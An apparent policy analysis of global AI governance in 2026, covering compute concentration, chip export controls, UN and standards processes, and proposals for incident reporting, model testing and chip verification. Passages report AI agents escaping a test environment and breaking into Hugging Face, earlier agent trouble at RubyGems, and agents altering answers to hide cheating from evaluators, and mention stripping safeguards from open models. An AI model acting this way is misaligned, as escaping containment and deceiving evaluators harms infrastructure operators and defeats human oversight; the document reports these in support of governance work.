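The panel took these figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, who searched news articles, research papers and company announcements for large systems. They estimated that they had found only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity as of March 2025, so the "500 largest" are roughly the 500 that outsiders could find. The list included about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's.

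China's share is especially uncertain. It was about 40 per cent in early 2022 in the same data, and the researchers could not tell whether that peak was real or came from gaps in their list. They still think the split between countries is broadly right, because they checked it against other data. Epoch AI's later estimate of the two countries' shares is also close to theirs.

The count is also old for such a fast-growing industry. The American systems in it totalled 850,000 H100-equivalents, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone now has more than a million. A newer survey, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, covers about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. Only three are Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to limits on what researchers can verify from public sources. The survey is therefore a better guide to the size of American data centres than to China's share.

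### Who owns the data centres and makes the chips

The country that hosts a data centre does not necessarily control it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Researchers at the University of Oxford studied nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe. They found AI chips in 132 of the companies' data-centre clusters, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a cluster, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to running AI models, not to training them.

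This count leaves out smaller local providers. A company in Kenya can also rent chips in another country over the internet, so a country without a data centre still has some access. But that access depends on a foreign supplier and on the laws of at least one foreign government.

American companies run 87 of these AI clusters worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Since the United States hosts only 26, about 60 or more must be in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, while Chinese companies operated 5 per cent by value. These are rough estimates, because the study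 could not identify an operator for about half the projects and had little information on China. But they support its main conclusion, that a government can host a data centre without controlling it.

Chip supply is even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which draws on the Oxford research, puts American chipmakers' share at over 95 per cent. According to the Scientific Panel, three companies each hold at least 80 per cent of the world market for their stage of production: Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in advanced manufacturing and ASML in the most advanced lithography. TSMC and ASML are outside the United States, so the panel's 75 per cent figure understates how much American companies depend on foreign ones.

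### Who writes the rules

In 2024 the United Nations advisory body on AI described a "global governance deficit". It compared the membership of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD, and found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none. The Scientific Panel repeats the number and credits it to the UN's trade and development agency.

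The finding does not show that anyone turned these countries away, since some may not have tried to join. But a government that had no part in drafting the principles still has reason to complain that richer countries presented them as global.

The claim that 118 countries have no seat in any major discussion of AI is no longer accurate, because the UN has since opened a forum to every member state. The Scientific Panel has eight members from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with two each from the United States and China. More than half of the written suggestions for the Geneva session came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026).

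They still have little influence over binding rules. The US government writes the chip controls, the EU wrote the AI Act, and neither gives other governments a vote. Many governments also lack the staff to use the seats they have. The panel reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and that even most rich countries' governments are short of technical experts. Without such experts to advise them, diplomats will find it hard to challenge a draft technical standard.

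Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, think the Geneva discussions also avoided difficult subjects. Military AI and domestic surveillance were largely missing, and speakers seldom named the companies or governments responsible for the harms they described. The Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses, but the criticism about surveillance is fair. Aneja and Gupta propose regular regional meetings with the power to shape the agenda, instead of one-off consultations that feed into a UN conference.

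### Companies at the table

Company executives took part in three prominent meetings or bodies in 2026. In June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and the French company Mistral to the G7 summit in Évian. They discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the leaders over lunch. Tanner and colleagues call this unprecedented. France also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the summit as partner countries.

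On 2 July, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Nigeria, Namibia, Togo and Singapore, the heads of UN agencies, and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andy Jassy of Amazon. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Getting them online is worthwhile, and would also bring the companies new customers.

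The change was clearest at the Security Council. In September 2025, it heard from the UN Secretary-General and two computer scientists. A year later, it heard from four briefers, three of whom ran AI companies.

No company got a vote through any of these seats. The G7 leaders wrote their own declarations, the commission cannot bind anyone, and the Council did not act on the executives' proposals. But executives get time with heads of government that campaigners and most small countries do not, and they can use it to influence which problems governments take up. It is difficult to measure how much this changes policy.

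Companies have far more power outside these meetings. According to the Scientific Panel, private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. They therefore decide what data to use, which safeguards to build in and when a model is ready for release. Barring executives from summits would leave those decisions with the companies.

Defenders of the companies' role argue mainly that the companies know things governments need to know. Companies' share of AI computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, according to *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). In 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, was less than a quarter as powerful as the largest company system. University and government researchers can seldom repeat what the leading labs do, so they cannot simply replace the labs as advisers. In the OpenAI and Anthropic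 incidents of summer 2026, for example, the companies had records of their agents' actions that no government had.

The defence is right that companies hold the knowledge, but they hold it partly because they do not have to share it. The panel points out that companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to give them. It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess by common standards. Drug companies also know their products best, yet regulators can demand their trial data. Governments could get much of this knowledge from AI companies by requiring disclosure and giving independent evaluators access to the models. Executives could still brief the Security Council, but its members would be able to check what they were told.

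### What African, Latin American and Indian leaders ask for

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was becoming concentrated among a few people and companies, based in even fewer countries. His complaint applies to China as well as the United States. Chinese diplomats usually complain about governments that restrict technology and say less about the size of AI companies, several of which are Chinese.

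In Geneva, Costa Rica made a more technical suggestion, that governments reach "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Countries would keep their own laws but agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. A small developer could then show that it complied with several countries' rules without paying for a separate certificate in each. The proposal does not depend on lifting any export controls, which suits Costa Rica as a member of Pax Silica.

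African governments have concentrated on money and building their own capacity. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they backed a declaration proposing a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, financed by public, private and charitable sources. Chatham House describes an African "AI factory" initiative that develops models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies. Local pricing helps a start-up that earns in Kenyan shillings avoid the exchange-rate risk of renting computing power in dollars.

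India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris summit in 2025 that governing AI also means ensuring access for everyone, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. China could agree with that, but India has sought access by joining Pax Silica and subsidising its own computing infrastructure, and it has stayed out of WAICO.

These governments share China's interest in capacity-building, and Brazil and several African countries have joined WAICO. They differ from Beijing mainly in what they would count as success, because ending the chip controls on China would not by itself give them any computing power.

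### Whether rationing chips is unfair

Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay by the law student Shivam Kumar, argues against sorting countries by how far Washington trusts them. It mainly criticises the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The UN Charter recognises all states as sovereign equals, and a 1986 UN declaration gives people a right to development. Kumar argues that if countries need advanced chips to develop, one government should not be able to ration them without giving reasons, hearing the countries affected or allowing an appeal. He compares the tiers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many developing countries saw as fixing an existing hierarchy in law, though states negotiated that treaty, unlike the tiers.

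The moral argument does not depend on the law. A hospital in a country that has never threatened the United States may have to wait for chips because a smuggler might use that country as a route to China, a risk the hospital did not create and cannot remove.

The legal argument is weaker. Kumar accepts that states have a generally recognised right to control their exports. The 1986 declaration is a General Assembly text, so it does not oblige anyone to sell. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit export restrictions but contain a broad exception for national security. A WTO panel rejected the American view that each state alone may judge when the exception applies, although it left governments wide discretion. No panel has ruled on AI chips, and the collapse of the WTO's appeals body makes such a case harder to settle.

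American security officials can reply that nobody can recall a chip once it has reached a Chinese military laboratory. They can also argue that public criteria would help smugglers plan, that a foreign government with a right of appeal could delay a decision until the chips were gone, and that the harm to development is now small. The country caps never took effect, and American licensing is not the main obstacle in most of Africa.

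This is a good reason to check buyers, but a weaker reason to favour friendly countries. BIS cited military support and investment among its reasons for easing the rules for the United Arab Emirates, then added a licence requirement for Brazil four months later. Alliances explain only part of this, because the new requirement also covers Singapore. The requirement does not apply to many American-owned data centres, which officials may find easier to police. As a result, a Brazilian company that wants to own its chips faces more paperwork than an American competitor in the same city.

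As a minimum, Kumar proposes published criteria, a role for affected countries in setting them, and some form of review. He admits that this would still sort countries into groups and that powerful states would have the most influence over the criteria. Washington could adopt part of this proposal without giving up any control, by telling a government such as Brazil's what it would have to do to get the licence requirement removed.

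### A global fund and shared compute

António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to help developing countries acquire skills, data and affordable computing power. The Scientific Panel still described the fund as a proposal in its July 2026 report. In early 2025, the hardware for xAI's Colossus supercomputer, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion. At that price, $3 billion would buy about 86,000 chips, before paying for buildings, electricity or training. That many chips would be a large gain for countries that have almost none, but $3 billion is less than 0.5 per cent of what the four biggest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

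Other plans are regional or national. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* lists a Brazilian pledge of $4 billion, a European plan to invest €200 billion, and a $500 million project led by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa to build five data centres in Africa. Spent entirely on chips at the price paid for Colossus, the $500 million would buy about 14,000. TechRepublic expects the five centres to meet only a fraction of demand.

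It is much easier to find out what governments and investors have promised than what they have spent. The $60 billion African fund is a target, and its backers still have to raise the money. Brazil's national AI plan is more concrete and supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. Sharing a country's existing machines in this way is cheaper than building new ones and can start sooner.

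McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects that a global fund could deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce. If Microsoft or Amazon contributed cloud credits instead of cash, for example, recipients would build their systems on those companies' services and might find it expensive to leave. Governments that buy AI services themselves can also remain dependent. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the "sovereign AI" packages Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments give buyers more control over data and infrastructure, but often rearrange their dependence on foreign suppliers rather than end it.

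A country with no computing power may reasonably prefer dependence to having nothing, and the terms of a fund can affect how dependent it becomes. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after download, and the panel notes that such models also let a country keep sensitive data at home. A fund that paid for chips outright and ran open models on them would leave its recipients much freer than one that handed out cloud credits, though it would probably still buy most of its chips from Nvidia. Such a fund would also have to pay for safety work, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer cannot step in.

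## Routes to common rules and how far each has got

A fund for chips would not by itself give governments any rules in common. States that disagree about who should govern AI could still agree on some rules through technical standards, narrow agreements on shared dangers, conditions on chip sales, or a roadmap from the UN's Global Dialogue. These routes need different people to agree:

| Route | Who must agree | What the rule would bind | Who would check |
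|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Members of a standards body | Nobody, until a law or contract requires the standard | Auditors and testing laboratories |
| Narrow agreements | Above all the United States and China | Governments, and AI companies through national law | Governments and independent evaluators |
| Conditional chip access | The exporting government and the buyer | Whoever owns or uses the chips | The exporting government, or an international inspectorate |
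| Global Dialogue roadmap | UN member states | Nobody legally | Each government for itself |

Two tests help to compare these routes. A route should give a real say to countries that have had little part in writing the rules so far, and both the United States and China should be willing to accept the result, since they build most of the world's advanced AI.

### How a technical standard is made

A technical standard is a published specification that lets different organisations do something, such as testing an AI model, in the same way. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), governments are the main members, and companies and universities can pay to take part. Delegates draft each standard in a study group. The ITU then invites comments on purely technical drafts for four weeks and approves them as ITU "recommendations" if nobody raises a serious objection. Drafts that affect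 regulation follow a slower procedure, in which one government can block approval at the final meeting.

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, one per country, and some of them are private. ISO is not part of the UN. It writes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A draft passes if at least two thirds of the committee's active members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Developing a standard usually takes about three years. One joint standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI systems.

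Neither body can make anyone use its standards, but governments and buyers can:

- **Procurement.** A health ministry can require every bidder for an AI contract to hold a certificate for a particular standard. Companies without one lose the sale.
- **National law.** Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows the matching standard that the EU has approved. The company may prove compliance in another way, but that is usually more work.
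- **Trade law.** World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country may therefore end up using a standard it had no part in writing.

Philippe Metzger, the head of the IEC, said that following such standards gives a company credibility, access to markets and easier financing (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

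### Why China has organised for standards work

In March 2025 the ITU adopted recommendation F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, is leading an effort to turn it into a working test system. At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, the ITU also launched a group on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines). The group's leaders are Chinese and its next meeting will be in Hangzhou. Another new group, on verifying the identity of AI agents, has wider support, including from Huawei, the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments.

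Arnaud Taddei of the American chip and software company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said of the Chinese, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves".

China has good reasons to put effort into ITU standards. Its government can direct a research institute and several companies toward the same goal and pay for years of meetings. Chinese companies also sell a lot of telecoms equipment in developing countries, where ITU recommendations carry weight. A leading American AI company gains less from taking part, because its customers already adopt its formats along with its products. An engineer it sends to a study group may produce nothing useful to the company for years, and many American firms prefer industry-run standards bodies. Neglecting the ITU makes sense for each company,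 even if it leaves all of them with less influence.

China can lead a group without controlling the result, because other members can object to an ITU draft or vote against an ISO one. The American standards body also runs the secretariat of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. But whoever writes the first draft chooses the tests, and everyone else has to argue for changes.

Standards do best on the second test, since the United States and China already belong to the ITU and ISO and would not have to concede anything about global governance. Their result on the first test is mixed, because almost every country can join the ITU but a government without AI engineers will struggle to influence a benchmark. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head and one of the summit's organisers, said binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

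Standards are also slow to develop. ISO usually needs three years, and developers will replace the best models several times in that period. A standard can specify how to measure whether a model helps a hacker, but governments still have to decide how much help to allow.

### A common definition of an AI incident

All four people who briefed the Security Council in September 2026 asked for some form of incident reporting or disclosure. Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the Scientific Panel, also wanted governments to agree on what counts as an incident. Without a shared definition, countries could count the Hugging Face break-in differently. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. One country might record a single incident, another might count the escape from the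 test environment and the break-in separately, and a third might leave it out because nobody was hurt. Adding up their reports would not show whether incidents were becoming more common.

OpenAI's agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes software code. If OpenAI had noticed and reported it at once, Hugging Face might have been better prepared in July. Xinhua reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Council for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about new threats.

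The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for incidents, but only between themselves. A wider group met in Paris on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, gives the text and lists the signatories: nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. France hosted the meeting, and the Élysée published the text under a more modest title, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

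The governments that signed the Paris text only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. They made a firmer promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

The United States and China could probably accept a common definition, because they will need one for the channel between them. Other countries would gain more from a system that also sent them warnings.

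### A ban on using AI for biological weapons

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested this ban to the Council as an agreement that every country could support. States that joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, including the United States and China, have already promised not to develop biological weapons, with or without AI. A new ban would therefore change little for governments. It would be more useful if it required them to regulate companies, for example by making developers test whether a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous and block any such help.

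Verifying compliance would be difficult because the convention has no inspectors. In September 2025 Trump proposed an AI-based verification system. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed his attention to the subject as timely. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament site The Trench, was more sceptical and pointed out that the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades.

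Open-weight models are a second difficulty. The Paris signatories acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which means editing such a model so that it stops refusing requests. A rule requiring safeguards that nobody could remove would hit Chinese companies hardest, since China's best models are open-weight, and Beijing might see it as an attack on its industry. A ban on misuse alone would be easier for China to accept but would put no duty on developers. Requiring developers to leave the most dangerous biological material out of training data might work as a compromise, because a user would then have to teach the model the missing knowledge.

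Of the narrow proposals, a ban on misuse has the best chance of support from both powers, but it has made little progress. Smaller countries would also have a say if governments negotiated it among the convention's members. In Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), campaigners asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Less than a month before that deadline, governments had not done so.

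### Testing models and verifying promises

Amodei also proposed ways for states to assess what the most powerful models can do and to verify each other's commitments. Verification matters most if companies or countries ever agree to slow down, since each will want proof that its rivals have done the same. According to Fortune (2026), a letter in July 2026 called for internationally coordinated tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Bengio, however, told the Council that the companies had created the race by their own choices and could already slow down.

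The Paris signatories went further on testing than on incidents. They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to a public collection of tests. The companies promised to disclose known risks and to keep the ability to shut down models within their control. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to refuse it.

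Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had asked for more in September, when they signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The signatories included three members of China's AI organisation WAICO (Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa) and members of the American-led Pax Silica, including Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Governments in both groups can evidently support the same safety text, though neither the United States nor China signed it.

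Britain hopes to bring those two in through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said he wanted a single set of global standards for safe AI development (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The G20 includes the United States, China and the African Union, but most small countries have no seat of their own, and any member can refuse to join a consensus. The United States will probably refuse, given its opposition to global governance.

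The British government has not published the details. In a written answer to Parliament on 27 November, the minister Chris Elmore promised to publish them after the G20's Miami summit. Three days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Xi has said much the same, so the principle should be easy to agree on, but it would be harder to agree on a test of whether a company had broken it.

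The tests can also fail. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* says the agents in the summer's incidents changed their answers to hide their cheating. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a model's answers alone. They also need access to its internal workings and activity records, which companies regard as trade secrets and governments may regard as national secrets. The United States and China are unlikely to give each other's experts that access. They could more easily run the same tests on their own models and exchange the results, but each would then have to trust the other's laboratories.

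### Chips in return for safeguards

A government that controls the supply of chips can ask for safeguards in return for access. The United States has already licensed chips for G42 and Humain on strict security conditions, and it requires laboratory checks on H200s before they go to China. Only the exporting government and the buyer have to agree, so this route can produce rules quickly. The next step could be chips that report their location. The Chip Security Act, which is part of the House's defence bill, would encourage them.

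One way to do this uses the speed of light. Suppose a company exports chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia. A trusted server in Singapore sends one of the chips a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that no other chip can produce. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

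maximum distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres from Singapore. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds.

The method can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away, because a slow reply may only mean a slow network. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline. Officials would know that the chip had stopped responding, which would give them a reason to investigate, but they would not know where it was. The method also cannot detect a Chinese company renting the chip over the internet while the chip stays in Malaysia as promised.

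### International checks on data centres

Inspections could cover what a location check misses. Under a system like the one for nuclear material, governments would declare every data centre above an agreed size. Other states could compare the declarations with satellite images, much as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, and inspectors could visit to count the chips.

Counting chips does not show what they are computing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full log of the training, and inspectors would rerun short parts of the training to check whether the log matched the saved records. In principle, this could show that a company had stayed below an agreed limit on training. No government has set up such a system. It would work less well for agents and other models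 in everyday use, because inspectors would also have to examine what customers were doing.

Buyers have reason to distrust these tools. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the H20 contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. A location check doesn't need a shutdown function, and foreign engineers could confirm that it had none if the design were published. But buyers would still have to trust whoever ran the servers and held the lists of chips.

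Governments may also object to foreign officials monitoring equipment on their territory. Chatham House warns American allies and other middle powers to be careful about relying for their security on AI systems they do not control, because the controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing wants them to. It recommends spreading digital infrastructure across like-minded states. After Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf, some governments might also hesitate to give anyone an exact list of their own.

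More ambitious schemes require more intrusive surveillance. Chatham House suggests combining limits on computing power for training with identity checks on cloud customers and restrictions on which requests people can send to a model. The three together would be harder to evade than one alone. But a company or government that restricts requests has to examine them, which is far more intrusive than knowing roughly where a chip is.

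Conditional access has produced rules, but most of them are American. The UAE had enough to offer Washington to bargain over the terms, but Kenya has much less to offer. Kenya would have more say if an international body published the same conditions for every buyer and let buyers help write them.

China would be very unlikely to accept tracking run by Washington. It might consider inspections that applied to everyone, but the current US administration would hardly open American data centres to them.

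### A roadmap from the Global Dialogue

The most ambitious proposal for the UN route came from New York University's Center on International Cooperation in January 2026. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want the Dialogue to produce a single Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes, two for each of three aims:

- **Managing risks:** a common framework for testing the most advanced models, and a declaration on protecting public information from AI-driven manipulation.
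- **Sharing benefits:** a framework for access to computing power, data and skills, with a voluntary fund, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI.
- **Aligning rules:** a system that helps countries recognise each other's AI rules, and a paper on how to coordinate the many bodies that work on AI.

The work would take 24 months. Governments would spend six months consulting and agreeing on the annexes, a year on detailed discussions, using evidence from the Scientific Panel, and six months negotiating a final text for the General Assembly. To include small countries, Camelli and de Mooij recommend regional workshops, online consultations and targets for a balanced mix of participants. Companies and campaigners would contribute at each stage, but governments would make the final decision.

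The timetable does not fit the Dialogue's mandate, because twenty-four months from January 2026 runs to early 2028 and the last scheduled session is in May 2027. The Dialogue also does not negotiate texts, so the Assembly would have to change the Dialogue's terms or hold the negotiations elsewhere. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from the regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions. The Geneva session in July produced a co-chairs' summary instead of the agreed outline of a roadmap that Camelli and de Mooij had hoped for.

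They expect resistance from governments that have invested in other processes, such as the G7's. They also argue that work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only when states combined scattered efforts in one agreement. These precedents support the method but give no reason to expect American backing. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement, voted against the UN's migration compact in 2018, and stayed out of the pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in 2025.

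Camelli and de Mooij would present the annexes as non-binding frameworks, which might make them easier for Washington to tolerate. But the declaration on information would contain "enforceable expectations" for online platforms, many of them American. It could also trouble China, because Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to align AI with democratic values, while Chinese law requires public AI models to reflect socialist values. China would probably welcome the annex on access to computing power, which matches what it already asks for at the UN.

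The roadmap would give excluded countries more say than any other route, but it is the least likely to win American agreement. Governments could improve its chances by starting with the annex on recognising each other's rules. That annex would set a minimum standard for documentation, much like Costa Rica's proposal in Geneva, and American companies might gladly use it even if their government had not signed. But a single package lets governments that mainly want computing power trade with those that mainly want safety tests, and agreeing the easiest annex first would leave the countries that need chips with less to bargain with later.
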